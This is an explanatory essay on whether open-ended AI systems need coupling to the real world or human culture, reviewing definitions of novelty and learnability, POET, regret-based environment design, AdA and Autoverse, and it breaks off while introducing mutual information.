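# Whether open-ended AI needs contact with the real world and human culture

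## What open-endedness is and what contact with the world could mean

Open-endedness is the capacity of a process to produce new things indefinitely. Biological evolution has it, and science and technology appear to have it too. An open-ended AI system is one or more programs whose successive products remain both novel and learnable to some observer. These products are usually called artifacts, and they can be almost anything an observer can inspect, such as a board game strategy, an aircraft design, a text or a simulated world. Researchers disagree about whether such a system could run indefinitely on its own resources. Some hold that it must draw on the internet, living human culture or physical reality, while others hold that a rich enough generated world would be sufficient.

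*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) traces the use of the term "open-ended" for intelligent machines back to 1969. A writer named Reader argued then that there is no end to the range of tasks people can master, so a machine could keep passing for a person only if it too kept learning. Much of the later work came from artificial life, the field that tries to reproduce lifelike behaviour in software. To the disappointment of the researchers who ran them, evolutionary programs in that field kept settling on a fixed point or repeating a cycle. Machine-learning researchers inherited this problem, along with a disagreement over whether the openness lies in the environment, which has to keep posing new problems, or in the agent, which needs its own motives to keep learning. The demand for outside contact comes most naturally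 to people who look to the environment, since the real world is the richest environment there is.

### The loop

Most open-ended systems repeat a simple cycle in which they generate candidates, usually by varying existing ones, test them, keep some, and build the next candidates from those. A clear example is POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which Wang, Lehman and colleagues introduced in 2019. It holds a population of simulated agents, each paired with an obstacle course. It generates new courses by making small changes to those it has kept, and looks for courses that are hard and that separate the agents from one another. From time to time POET also moves an agent from one course to another, and these transfers lead to agents that can solve courses that direct training cannot teach them to solve.

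The cycle can be slow. FunSearch, a system that evolves computer programs in search of new mathematics, needed about a million iterations to find one useful new rule for packing items into bins (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, *Position*, 2026).

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, divide learning into two nested loops. The inner loop trains on the data the system currently has, and the outer loop searches for more. They worry about static simulators, whose set of adjustable features stays the same throughout training. In the computer game NetHack, for example, levels vary between sessions, but a predefined list of parameters governs how. The outer loop can then only choose among settings, and although their number may be vast, every experience falls within the domain the designers set out to simulate. This observation is the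 main basis for the suspicion that closed worlds run out of new things to learn.

### Novelty, learnability and the noisy television

The definition now most used in this debate comes from a group at Google DeepMind. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) call a system open-ended for a given observer if and only if the sequence of artifacts it produces is novel to that observer and learnable. Sheth and colleagues adopt this definition, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis on training agents outside fixed datasets and environments, uses a version of it.

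Formally, the system produces artifacts $X_1, X_2, X_3$ and so on. The observer has a statistical model, which can be a learning algorithm or a person's expectations. At time $t$, having seen everything up to $X_t$, the observer predicts some later artifact $X_T$. The loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures how far off the prediction turns out to be, so a high loss means a big surprise. The system displays novelty if

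$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Freeze the observer's knowledge at time $t$. Whichever future artifact one then picks, a still less predictable one comes later. (The loss need not grow without limit. It can creep towards a ceiling, as long as it never stops climbing.) The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

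Here the artifact stays fixed, and the observer predicts it better after seeing more of the history. Hughes and colleagues concede that this is strict, since a real learner's predictions sometimes get worse, and they suggest a looser condition that lets the loss fail to fall with some small probability $\delta$.

Hughes and colleagues use a noisy television to show why both novelty and learnability are needed. Suppose the set shows one of four colours at each moment, at random and with equal chances. An observer who starts with a wrong idea of the chances will improve by watching, so the display is learnable. On the usual logarithmic measure, expected surprise falls towards two bits a frame and stays there, because the remaining uncertainty is chance and nobody can learn anything further from it. The display isn't novel, though, because all frames come from the same distribution, so at any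 given moment any two future frames are equally hard to predict. Hughes and colleagues say novelty is lost once the observer's model has converged, but by the letter of the inequality it was missing from the first frame.

If someone uses a remote control to switch the TV every so often to a new, arbitrary distribution, each switch may bring a surprise. But the channels are unrelated, so this time learnability fails, because having watched nine of them doesn't help with the tenth.

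A definition based on novelty alone does not easily exclude such a television. Sigaud and colleagues earlier proposed such a definition, in which a process is open-ended for an observer if, at every moment, it will later produce something the observer counts as new. They offered it as an elementary core to which others could add properties, and learnability is one such addition.

Another complaint is that the two conditions measure interest but not competence. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) observe that an agent could keep producing novel and learnable policies forever without learning anything that improves its performance. They prefer to count bit-equivalents, the least information about an environment that an agent needs to reach a given expected reward. The complaint is fair if the goal is to measure ability. It matters less if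 the question is only whether novelty ever stops, though it is a reason not to interpret sustained novelty as progress.

### For whom, and for how long

Under this definition, whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find each design unexpected but learn nothing from the series. An engineering student would be surprised by the designs and learn from them, so the system is open-ended for the student. An alien with vast knowledge of aerodynamics would understand every design without being surprised.

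Go is a more realistic example. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, produced a series of ever stronger strategies that expert players find novel and can study to improve their own game. An observer who already knew perfect play would never see anything new. An average player eventually finds the moves too strange to learn from, so for that player the system stops being open-ended even though it is still improving. Open-endedness also doesn't guarantee a thorough search. Researchers later found ways to beat reimplementations of AlphaZero using strategies that are simple enough for amateurs to learn but that years of self-play had not produced.

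The observer also decides what counts as interesting by choosing the loss, which determines the features worth predicting. It must fix the loss in advance, without knowledge of the system, because otherwise it could ignore the system's artifacts and take an interest in its own inventions instead. The observer may, however, be part of the system. Hughes and colleagues use the term "proxy observer" for a component that judges novelty and learnability on behalf of the people outside and uses those judgments to guide the search. A sealed system could therefore, at least in theory, contain its own observer.

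Whether a system is open-ended depends on the time horizon as well as the observer. A system is infinitely open-ended if novelty and learnability continue over any horizon. It is finitely open-ended, with horizon $\tau$, if they hold for all artifacts up to time $\tau$. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, a DeepMind agent trained on simulated three-dimensional tasks. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, which they attribute to the limited richness of the tasks and the limited size of the agent's network. They class AdA as finitely open-ended, with a horizon of roughly one month.

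Sometimes the observer's own limits put an end to open-endedness. Someone who reads Wikipedia in a well-chosen order will find surprising articles for a very long time, and each will help them understand the next, until their memory fills up and they start to forget what they read earlier. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will find the chain rule harder than before, so the sequence is no longer learnable for them.

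No experiment can establish infinite open-endedness, because every run stops. Evidence about it has to come from proofs, or from plateaus that show where a particular system stopped progressing. An engineer may not need infinite open-endedness, since fifty years of useful discoveries would be plenty, even though they are finite.

Foundation models, which developers pretrain on broad human data and adapt to many tasks, are an example of systems that are not open-ended. If the training data are fixed and an observer can model them, the model's output eventually stops surprising that observer. A person may still find such a model inexhaustible, for the same reason that Wikipedia seems inexhaustible. Hughes and colleagues allow for two exceptions. Developers periodically retrain these models on new data, some of which comes from the models' own interactions with people and the world. A model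 might also recombine ideas within its context, the material it is given to work with, provided that some external measure of validity separates good combinations from bad ones. Both exceptions add something that was not in the original dataset.

### Five grades of coupling

Neither inequality mentions the outside world. A system that never exchanged a byte with anyone could satisfy both, so the claim that open-endedness needs contact is a further claim, and it needs its own argument. It also needs a definite idea of contact. Coupling, in the sense used from here on, is any channel by which information or effects pass between the system and the world outside it. It comes in grades:

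| Grade of coupling | What enters while the system runs | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed world written by designers | Nothing | Nothing, apart from what observers see |
| Sealed world containing frozen human data | Nothing new; older text, images or recordings are inside from the start | Nothing, apart from what observers see |
| Refreshed read-only feed | New text, data or measurements | Nothing, apart from what observers see |
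| Exchange through human intermediaries | People's choices, answers and test results | Artifacts and requests, on which people may or may not act |
| Free action on the internet or in the physical world | Whatever comes back | Messages, purchases, code or movements that nobody approves one by one |

Tierra, an artificial-life program from 1991, is at the sealed end of the spectrum. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes how small self-copying programs competed in Tierra for shared memory. The designer wrote a single ancestor by hand, and parasites evolved from it, followed by parasites of those parasites. Even a world like this is partly a product of human culture, because somebody chose the rules. Hughes and colleagues make a similar point about Go, arguing that people find the Go program's discoveries interesting largely because people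 invented the game.

Frozen human data means text, images or recordings that were collected once and then fixed, including whatever a pretrained model has stored. In *SIMA 2* (2025), for example, an agent practised inside Genie 3, a learned world model, which is a neural network that produces the next state of a world when given an action. The agent improved on nearly all its training tasks, often by 25 points or more, though the paper presents this as a preliminary demonstration. Results that rely on frozen data are hard to interpret. When language-model agents in a simulation converge on a social norm, they may have invented it or retrieved it from their pretraining. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the line between the two thin. An experimenter can therefore mistake something people wrote years ago for a product of the closed loop.

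The clearest example of why a system might need a refreshed feed comes from Jiang and colleagues, who describe a virtual assistant that answers questions and shops for its user. If it is trained only once, on a fixed set of conversations, it falls behind as events, products and even everyday language change. A refreshed feed would solve this problem. Keeping such a system strictly read-only is harder than it looks, because even a search query sends a message to a live website. The system would have to work from copies delivered to it.

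With human intermediaries, the system's outputs also reach the world, but people handle them first. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that people could select which artifacts survive, change the incentives during the search, or stop an agent that is about to do harm. They add that this kind of search needs so much human effort that it can become too expensive to run.

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) aim for free action, and complain that artificial life has mostly stayed in worlds that researchers designed. They gave six language-model agents memory, network access and a means of payment, and left them to run for about twelve weeks. The agents were not completely free. An agent cannot obtain an identity or a wallet by itself, so the researchers opened accounts, repaired failures and made changes that the agents asked for. OpenLife therefore belongs partly to each of the last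 two grades, as real systems often will.

In the loop of generating, testing and keeping, the outside world might supply new problems and environments, information, a judge of what is interesting, a physical check on whether an artifact works, or a place in which agents can live and trade. These require different kinds of contact. A read-only feed is enough to score a forecast of next month's weather, because the weather happens anyway, but finding out what a newly designed molecule does requires somebody to make it first.

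### Three readings of "requires"

The word "requires" is also ambiguous. The in-principle reading is that no system can produce endless novelty of any kind without contact. The practical reading is that a sealed system might do so with unlimited time and computing power, but not with the resources we could feasibly give it. The human-relevance reading is that a sealed system might produce endless novelty with feasible resources and still produce nothing that people have a reason to care about.

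The in-principle reading is the boldest, and a single sealed system with provably endless novelty would refute it. Its best support is a conditional result by Avestimehr and colleagues, reported in *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026). The result concerns a system's generative support, meaning the set of things it has any chance of producing. If retraining never adds to that set, an autonomous system cannot discover valid artifacts outside it. Whether that condition holds depends on the system. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) draws a blunter distinction between closed systems, which can be complex, and open-ended ones, which allow true novelty. This is a way of defining the terms, and a defender of rich generated worlds would say that a system can be both closed and open-ended.

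Hughes and colleagues make an explicitly practical claim about training data. They argue that nobody is likely to efficiently collect, in advance, a fixed dataset sufficient for superhuman intelligence, but they do not say such a dataset is impossible. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, also argue in practical terms that simulation and self-generated data lack verifiable signal from the real world. Testing such claims requires comparing how far a sealed system and one coupled to the world get at the same cost, and the answer may change as computing gets cheaper.

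Contact with the world can be read as relevance to humans because open-endedness depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues warn that in a domain as broad as all of mathematics or all proteins, an open-ended search may produce obscure theorems and useless proteins. A machine observer might find the whole series novel and learnable, though people would not. It is unclear how much contact would prevent this. A fixed record of human interests could be enough if those interests didn't change, but the faster they change, the more necessary a live connection looks.

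The three readings are easy to confuse because the in-principle claim, if true, would imply the practical and human-relevance claims wherever the novelty is meant to be endless. Those two claims do not imply the in-principle claim. An example of a sealed world that never runs out of novelty would refute the in-principle claim, but the other two could still be true.

### The case against the sandbox

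A sandbox is an environment built to stop a system from affecting the world outside it. Open-ended search has mostly run in simulation because of cost. In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues judged that running it in the real world was too expensive to be practical, so agents would have to train in simulation and transfer afterwards. Safety is the other reason, since a system that is unpredictable by definition is hard to vet in advance. Sheth and colleagues count sandboxing among the measures that could reduce the risk while methods of oversight mature. They also note the objection that such limits may prove ineffective, or so restrictive that they destroy what made open-ended systems worth having. They respond that they want early analysis of the risks and no broad restraint on development. That is reasonable as policy, but it leaves open whether a contained system can stay open-ended.

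The sceptic argues that open-endedness requires coupling to the outside world, which a sandbox removes. If so, either a sandboxed search eventually stops producing anything new, or the sandbox is not fully sealed.

The argument is valid only if "coupling" means the same thing in both premises, and it may not. A sandbox, by definition, blocks effects on the outside. It need not block incoming information, so the sealed worlds, the frozen library and the read-only feed are all compatible with a strict sandbox. Human intermediaries are a borderline case, because the system can affect the outside through what they carry out. Containment would limit an open-ended search little if a frozen library or a feed is enough to sustain it. But if every new artifact has to be tested on customers, critics or chemicals before the search can build on it, no system can stay open-ended for long inside a strict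 sandbox.

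## Worlds generated by rules, and where learning in them levels off

The strictest sandbox contains only a world its designers wrote, with no library and no incoming data feed. Jiang and colleagues argue in detail that learning in such a world has to stop. They begin by asking what an agent gains from exploring a static simulator.

### What exploration adds to a fixed world

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, collects rewards and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. An agent that always repeats the actions that have brought the most reward so far easily gets stuck, so designers often add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states or for outcomes the agent failed to predict. Even an agent made very curious in this way may not keep learning forever.

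Jiang and colleagues answer this by treating the simulator as if it were a dataset. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the complete record of one run, with every state, action and reward. The simulator fixes the probability $P(\tau\mid\pi,s_0)$ of each trajectory for any policy $\pi$ and starting state $s_0$. What the agent experiences over a whole training run is an average of these probabilities over the policies it tries and the states it starts in:

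$$P(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,s_0}\big[P(\tau\mid\pi,s_0)\big].$$

A curiosity bonus changes the mix of policies, so the agent meets more of the possible trajectories and meets the rare ones more often. This can make a big difference to how fast it learns. But however curious the agent is, it will never meet a trajectory that has probability zero under every policy.

The argument shows that learning in a static simulator has a limit, but not that any learner will get near it. The rules of Go are a static simulator too, and AlphaZero kept finding strategies in them that surprised expert players. A more immediate problem is the narrow range of skills that a simulator can teach. Jiang and colleagues point out that nobody could trust an agent that is good at everything in Minecraft to drive a car.

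They therefore want an outer loop that fetches new data. Designers can do this by hand, extending a simulator wherever it falls short, but this is laborious and reflects their biases. Alternatively, the learner can gather data by interacting with users and websites, which carries a different risk.

One example is a virtual assistant that shops for its user. Its designers train it in a simulation of the web and refine the simulation with the pages it visits. Early on, the assistant finds good deals on Amazon and goes there more often, which adds more Amazon pages to the simulation. It then gets better at using Amazon and earns more reward there. Eventually it stops visiting other shops, even if they have better deals.

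Jiang and colleagues describe this end state with an equation from the study of performative prediction, which concerns models whose predictions change the data they later learn from. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from using a model with those parameters, and $\mathcal{L}(Z,\theta)$ for the model's error on a piece of data $Z$. The learner is stuck at $\theta^*$ if

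$$\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta^*)}\big[\mathcal{L}(Z,\theta)\big].$$

$\theta^*$ appears on both sides because it is the best model for the data it collects. Retraining on that data returns the same model, which collects the same data again. The average error at this point may be tiny, because the model never encounters the cases it would get wrong.

The assistant in this story has access to the live web and still stops learning, so contact with the world is not enough to keep a learner improving. A bonus for trying unfamiliar shops would help it. In a static simulator, such a bonus only delays the point at which learning stops, because learning also stops once the agent finds the best possible policy. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the outer loop must seek out data on which the current model does badly, and must be able to move on to new kinds of environment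 once the model has mastered the old ones.

### Programs that invent the worlds

A program inside the sandbox could invent the new environments, since nothing so far requires them to come from outside. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposed building an "AI-generating algorithm" that would learn everything needed for general intelligence, so that people would not have to design the parts and fit them together. It would search over network architectures and learning algorithms, and generate its own training environments. Clune considered this last task the hardest and the least studied.

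Clune agrees that agents eventually stop learning anything new in fixed worlds. Self-play produced superb players of Go and strong players of the video game Dota, because whenever a player improves, so does its opponent. But the board and the rules stay the same, and he says that no amount of self-play in virtual soccer will produce an agent that can drive, write poetry or do science. He proposes letting an algorithm optimise the environments as well as the agents. He calls this a bet that general intelligence will emerge entirely inside simulated worlds, in agents that learn so efficiently that they could pick up the particulars of our world afterwards.

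Clune's main evidence is biological evolution, a simple procedure that produced the human mind. Along the way, problems and solutions gave rise to one another. Gazelles, for instance, created an opening for cheetahs, and cheetahs for the microorganisms that live inside them. Evolution had no human culture to draw on, so it is strong evidence against the view that every kind of open-endedness depends on culture. It is weaker evidence that a simulation could do the same, because evolution ran on real physics and chemistry across a whole planet. Clune acknowledges that it took an unfathomable amount of computation. He predicts that researchers will work out what environments contributed to the process and reproduce it with many orders of magnitude less computation, but nobody has yet tested this at anything like that scale.

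A program that invents worlds needs a criterion for choosing which ones to keep. Clune thinks the obvious one, rewarding environments that make agents more intelligent, would fail. Breeding bacteria for high IQ scores, for example, would get nowhere because every bacterium would score zero, leaving no basis for choosing among them. Even where scores varied, selecting by them might well lead the search into a dead end.

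Clune suggests a different criterion as a starting point for experiments. He would keep an environment if agents from earlier environments learn it faster than beginners do and still make progress in it. Earlier experience can only help if the worlds share some structure, such as common laws of physics, which the channels of the randomly switched television lacked. Requiring progress excludes worlds that are trivial or impossibly hard. Together, the two conditions are close to Hughes and colleagues' learnability and novelty, with agents as the observer.

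### How POET chooses its next world

POET, which pairs simulated walkers with obstacle courses, is an early attempt to build such a generator. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments in which a two-legged walker has to cross a two-dimensional landscape. A short list of numbers specifies each course: the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of stairs, and the roughness of the ground. The system starts with one flat course and one untrained walker, then repeats the following steps.

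1. POET looks for courses on which the resident walker scores at least 200 points, which usually means it can reach the end. (A score of 230 counts as solving the course.) It copies some of these courses and changes their numbers at random, producing up to 512 candidates.
2. It gives each candidate a walker copied from an existing one and discards the candidate if the walker scores below 50 or above 300, since such a course is too hard or too easy to be useful.
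3. It gives priority to the surviving candidates that differ most from the courses it already has, and admits a few. At most 20 courses are active at once, and the oldest make way for new ones.
4. Every walker trains on its own course. At intervals POET also tries each walker on the other courses, and if a visitor outperforms the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The transfers can improve agents in ways a designer would be unlikely to plan. In one run, training on a harder course helped a walker do better on an easier one. The walker had first learned to shuffle on its knees on flat ground. At iteration 400, POET copied the course and added small stumps, and the walker's descendant there kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it replaced the kneeling one. With further training it scored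 349 points there, while the kneeling walker reached only 309 with the same amount of computation.

Wang and colleagues then checked whether simpler methods could solve the courses POET had created. They first trained new walkers directly on three of the courses, with five attempts at each. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. These walkers learned to move forward and then freeze in front of the first serious obstacle, because falling carried a 100-point penalty. The researchers also tried a conventional curriculum, which changed the course step by step from flat ground towards the target and used the same computing budget as POET. It solved many of the easier targets but fell well short of the harder ones. When they ran POET with transfers switched off, it solved no courses in the hardest class. These controls are good evidence that a program can find a sequence of training worlds that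 beats an obvious hand-made sequence, at least in this domain.

The first version of POET measured how different two courses were by comparing their lists of numbers, so its measure of novelty was specific to obstacles such as stumps and gaps. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced this with a measure that works in any domain. The program runs all its agents, including archived ones, in each new environment. It clips extremely low or high scores, because they indicate complete failure or complete mastery, and then ranks the agents by score. It measures the difference between two environments by how much their rankings differ. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but comes first where it must step over high stumps.

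This measure matters for the debate about contact because it uses only the agents themselves to detect new kinds of challenge. A sealed system can therefore have its own working standard of novelty, though challenges that are new in this sense may not interest people.

### How a regret-based teacher chooses

Unsupervised environment design, a related family of methods, treats the choice of worlds as a game between two programs. A teacher proposes settings for an adjustable environment, and a student tries to do well in the environment those settings produce. The curriculum depends on how the designers reward the teacher. If the reward is constant, every setting is equally good for the teacher, so it can choose at random. A teacher rewarded for the student's failures would soon learn to propose impossible environments, because the student always fails in them.

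Regret avoids this. It is the difference between the reward that the best possible policy would expect in an environment $e$ and the reward that the student's policy $\pi$ expects there:

$$R(\pi,e)=V^{*}(e)-V^{\pi}(e).$$

Suppose that reaching the exit of a maze is worth 10 points. A maze without an exit gives the best policy and the student 0 points each, so regret is 0 and the teacher gains nothing by proposing it. A straight corridor that the student always completes also has zero regret, since both score 10. A maze that has an exit, but in which the student averages only 2 points, has a regret of 8. The teacher therefore looks for mazes that are solvable and that this student does not yet solve. The student trains on them, its regret there falls, and the teacher has to look elsewhere. If the game reaches equilibrium, the student has a policy that makes its greatest regret as small as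 possible:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\min_{\pi}\max_{e}R(\pi,e).$$

Nobody knows $V^{*}(e)$ for a newly invented maze, so researchers use stand-ins, such as the error in the student's forecast of its own reward. A student that misjudged an environment probably has something to learn there, but it will also keep misjudging an environment governed by chance, however long it trains. Jiang and colleagues warn that these estimates must exclude surprise caused by randomness, or the teacher will increasingly choose random environments.

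Opponents are part of the environment too. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MAESTRO, which trains a student for two-player games. MAESTRO maintains a population of opponents and stores, for each one, the environments in which the student's regret against that opponent was high. As training went on, laser-tag arenas gained more walls and racing tracks gained more sharp turns. It was important to choose opponent and environment together, because picking the worst opponent and the worst environment separately did not produce the pair with the highest regret.

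Unlike POET's search, the regret game has a natural stopping point, an equilibrium at which the student can no longer reduce its worst-case regret and the teacher can do no better by proposing different settings. This suits someone who wants a robust agent, but not someone who wants endless novelty, because within a fixed list of settings a better teacher and student may just reach that point sooner. Jiang and colleagues accordingly classed this whole line of work, as it stood in 2022, as exploration within static simulators.

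### Is a generator that can write any program still static?

Defenders of generated worlds can reply that the lists of settings are to blame. POET's first simulator could not make a door, a body of water or a game of chess. Clune wanted an encoding that could produce any possible learning environment, which he called "Darwin Complete" by analogy with Turing-complete computers, which can run any program. A neural network could serve as such an encoding. Recurrent networks, which feed their output back into themselves, are Turing complete, so in theory one could generate anything from a set of labelled images to a three-dimensional world with sound and smell.

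In an early test, Clune's group trained a network to produce practice images for a second network learning to read handwritten digits. People wouldn't recognise the images as digits, yet the second network learned to read real digits from them four times faster than it did from real examples. This shows that useful training data need not resemble the world. But the researchers adjusted the image generator according to how well the second network read real digits, which people had written and labelled, so the result doesn't show that a generator can work without real-world data.

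A generator that can write any program escapes the main complaint Jiang and colleagues make about static simulators, which is that they offer only experiences from the limited domain their designers had in mind. The open-ended search they would like to see also ranges over all programs in a Turing-complete language. One could argue that such a generator still fits the definition of static, because its set of adjustable features stays constant: the only feature is the text of the program. But Jiang and colleagues note that all possible environments could be numbered and combined into a single universal one. If that were enough to make a generator static, everything would be static and the word would distinguish nothing. The reply therefore succeeds on the question of what a closed system can express.

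The difficulty is finding the worthwhile programs. Let $C(m,\pi)$ be the learning potential of an environment program $m$ for an agent with policy $\pi$. Searching for the $m$ that maximises $C$ runs into trouble straight away. Almost all strings of code are malformed, so it could take an astronomical number of attempts to find the first program that runs. Programs that do run will mostly be nonsense from a human point of view. And once the search finds a few that work, it may linger among their near relatives. Jiang and colleagues therefore add two terms:

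$$m^{*}=\arg\max_{m}\Big(C(m,\pi)+\alpha_D\sum_{m_i\in\hat{\mathcal{M}}}\Delta_D(m,m_i)-\sum_{k}\alpha_k\,\Delta_G(m,m_k)\Big).$$

The first sum rewards a program for being far from the programs $m_i$ that the search has already found. The second penalises it for being far from a set of seed programs $m_k$, which people choose to represent tasks they care about. The weights $\alpha_D$ and $\alpha_k$ determine how much the reward and penalty count, and $\Delta_D$ and $\Delta_G$ measure distance between programs. Jiang and colleagues call the pull towards the seeds grounding.

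Grounding brings the outside world back in, though perhaps only a little of it. The equation requires a finite set of seeds, which people could write down before anyone seals the sandbox. Jiang and colleagues add that people can revise the seeds as the search proceeds. The search still works if they don't, but it loses relevance, though only as fast as people's interests change. Using too many seeds or weighting them too heavily also does harm, because the stepping stones to a useful environment may look nothing like it. Jiang and colleagues leave open how much grounding is right.

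Clune worried that a fully expressive encoding might be too expressive to search, and suggested confining all environments to a simulator based on our own laws of physics. That would narrow the search and make the resulting skills more useful in the real world. He also suggested giving the environment generator access to the internet, so that it could build tasks from real images, videos and textbooks. He presents this as a way to speed things up, while Jiang and colleagues consider the internet one of the few domains rich and relevant enough to study open-ended learning in at all. The two sides agree about fixed simulators and the value of grounding, but differ over whether it is enough to provide human knowledge once.

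A sealed generator clearly isn't enough for the shopping assistant. It could write a program that exactly reproduces next year's shops and their prices, but it could also write countless others that are just as plausible, and it has no way to identify the right one. This objection doesn't apply to a task like mathematics, where the right answers don't depend on what happens outside the generator.

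### What stopped the systems that people have built

What a generator could express in principle is weak evidence of what learners have actually encountered. When progress in a generated world slows, the world may contain nothing new to learn, the learner may be too small to learn more, or it may need more compute. Each problem has a different remedy, and only the first supports the case for contact with the real world and human culture.

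The main reason given for POET levelling off is the way it encodes terrain. Wang and colleagues argued in 2020 that the original encoding, a list of numbers, could describe only a finite number of obstacle types with regular shapes, so innovation would necessarily end eventually. They replaced the list with a neural network that generates terrain from coordinates and can add ever finer detail. This allows far more courses, but each is still a landscape to walk across. Hughes and colleagues likewise expect POET to level off once its agents can solve every possible terrain.

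The original experiments did not reach that point. Each of the three main runs lasted up to 25,200 iterations and took about 10 days on 256 processor cores. Harder courses took more iterations to solve, averaging 638 in the easiest of three difficult classes and 2,178 in the hardest. The walkers' networks were also tiny. Each had 24 inputs, two layers of 40 units and 4 outputs, which amounts to fewer than 3,000 adjustable numbers. Since POET admits only courses on which some walker can make a start, walkers that cannot learn anything harder would halt the search long before it ran out of new terrain. The encoding sets an outer limit, but the 2019 runs don't show that the search would reach it before running into the limits of computing time or the walkers' ability to learn.

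Among these systems, AdA has the best-documented plateau, which began after about a month of training. The agent learned in XLand2, a three-dimensional world with 25 billion task variants that combine different layouts with different games. Its training favoured the variants with the most learning potential. The figure of 25 billion overstates the variety of these tasks, since they all come from the same stock of objects and rules, and 35 binary digits are enough to specify any one of them.

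Experiments give some support to the view that both the tasks and the network limited AdA. Hughes and colleagues report that AdA's developers found the agent could cope with a wider range of environments when it had a larger network or more tasks. Hughes and colleagues also think that AdA would almost certainly not remain open-ended with ten times as much computation, which would mean that compute alone was not the obstacle, but they are extrapolating from a flattening curve. None of this shows that AdA needed contact with anything outside its simulated world. The next things to try would have been a richer sealed world and a larger network.

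In *Autoverse*, Earle and Togelius (2024) write that nobody had yet seen truly open-ended learning in virtual environments, and that learning "generally stops at a rather low capability ceiling". They suspect this is at least partly because the environments are so poor, since even a capable and motivated agent would not learn much in an empty white room. They also offer another hypothesis, unrelated to the richness of the world. Rewards in a newly generated environment may be so rare that an untrained agent never stumbles on the actions that lead to them, and so never starts learning. A richer world might even make this problem worse.

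Autoverse, built in response, addresses both suspicions. It generates games on a grid of tiles, and almost everything about a game can change, including its rules. Each rule replaces one small pattern of tiles with another. The first game is a maze in which the player earns a point for eating food. It also has several blank rules that do nothing until random mutations fill them in. A mutated rule might turn a wall into food whenever the player pushes against it, so that the best strategy is to eat the walls. Mutations can also change the rewards, so the same red tile may add points in one game and subtract them in another. A player therefore can't rely on habits from earlier games.

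To get around rare rewards, Earle and Togelius first have a search program play the games by trying out sequences of moves. They measure a game's difficulty by the number of positions the program visits before it finds its best solution, and evolution favours the difficult games. A neural network learns to imitate the solutions, then begins reinforcement learning in games that continue to evolve, now selected for the errors in the network's predictions of its own reward. Earle and Togelius report that this head start made the agents better and more general.

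The evolved games show how a sealed system can satisfy its own criterion without producing much of value. Most of them were chaotic, with the majority of tiles changing at every step. Earle and Togelius offer a likely reason. Their search program saves effort when a position repeats, which rarely happens in a chaotic game, so the search takes longer and the game counts as difficult. Evolution could therefore reach a high score by making games chaotic. The rules of Autoverse do not prevent better games, so the problem was at least partly the measure used to select them.

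It is also unclear how much the games differed. On games kept back from training, imitating agents that could see a game's rules scored about 166 on average, and those that could not scored about 152, with a spread of roughly 15 points either way. The agents without the rules still got over 90 per cent of the score, so they had evidently found strategies that work in many of the games. Earle and Togelius nevertheless conclude that the mechanics vary enough to make the rules indispensable. The low ceiling that prompted the project may be real, but these first results do not establish whether poor worlds caused it.

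Language models that write code could generate worlds with far fewer built-in limits. *From Text to Life* (Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues, 2024) surveys the early attempts. Some researchers trained language models to produce varied, playable levels for a puzzle game or for Super Mario. These levels run on the original game's engine, so the worlds remain static in Jiang and colleagues' sense. Another system fed the agent's results back to the generator so that it would keep producing suitable environments. Nisioti and colleagues call code-writing models "universal environment generators", which they say could become open-ended if a search process rewarded diversity and allowed the system to improve itself. This was still a prospect in 2024, and the survey reports no long run that would show whether such a system levels off.

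A code-writing model addresses one of the problems Jiang and colleagues foresaw. It has learned from a great deal of working code, so its programs usually run and tend to resemble things people build. In terms of coupling, the system is still a sealed world, but one that now contains frozen human data, as do learned world models such as Genie. The SIMA 2 agent's gains in worlds generated by Genie 3 are among the more striking recent results with generated environments, but improvement over one stretch of training does not show where learning will level off.

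To find the cause of a plateau, an experimenter would have to enlarge the world, the learner and the budget one at a time, keeping the other two fixed. AdA's developers came closest to this, and they found no single cause. Without a comparison against a coupled system on the same budget, a plateau in a generated world is evidence against that world and that learner, but only weak evidence against sealed worlds in general.

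## How much a closed loop can learn

A claim about all closed loops, in which a system learns only from its own output, needs a mathematical argument. Researchers usually use one from information theory that sets a limit on what such a system can learn about anything outside itself.

### Mutual information and the data processing inequality

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For two uncertain quantities $X$ and $Y$,

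$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

This is zero if $X$ and $Y$ are independent, and it cannot exceed the entropy $H(X)$, the uncertainty about $X$ before anyone observes $Y$.

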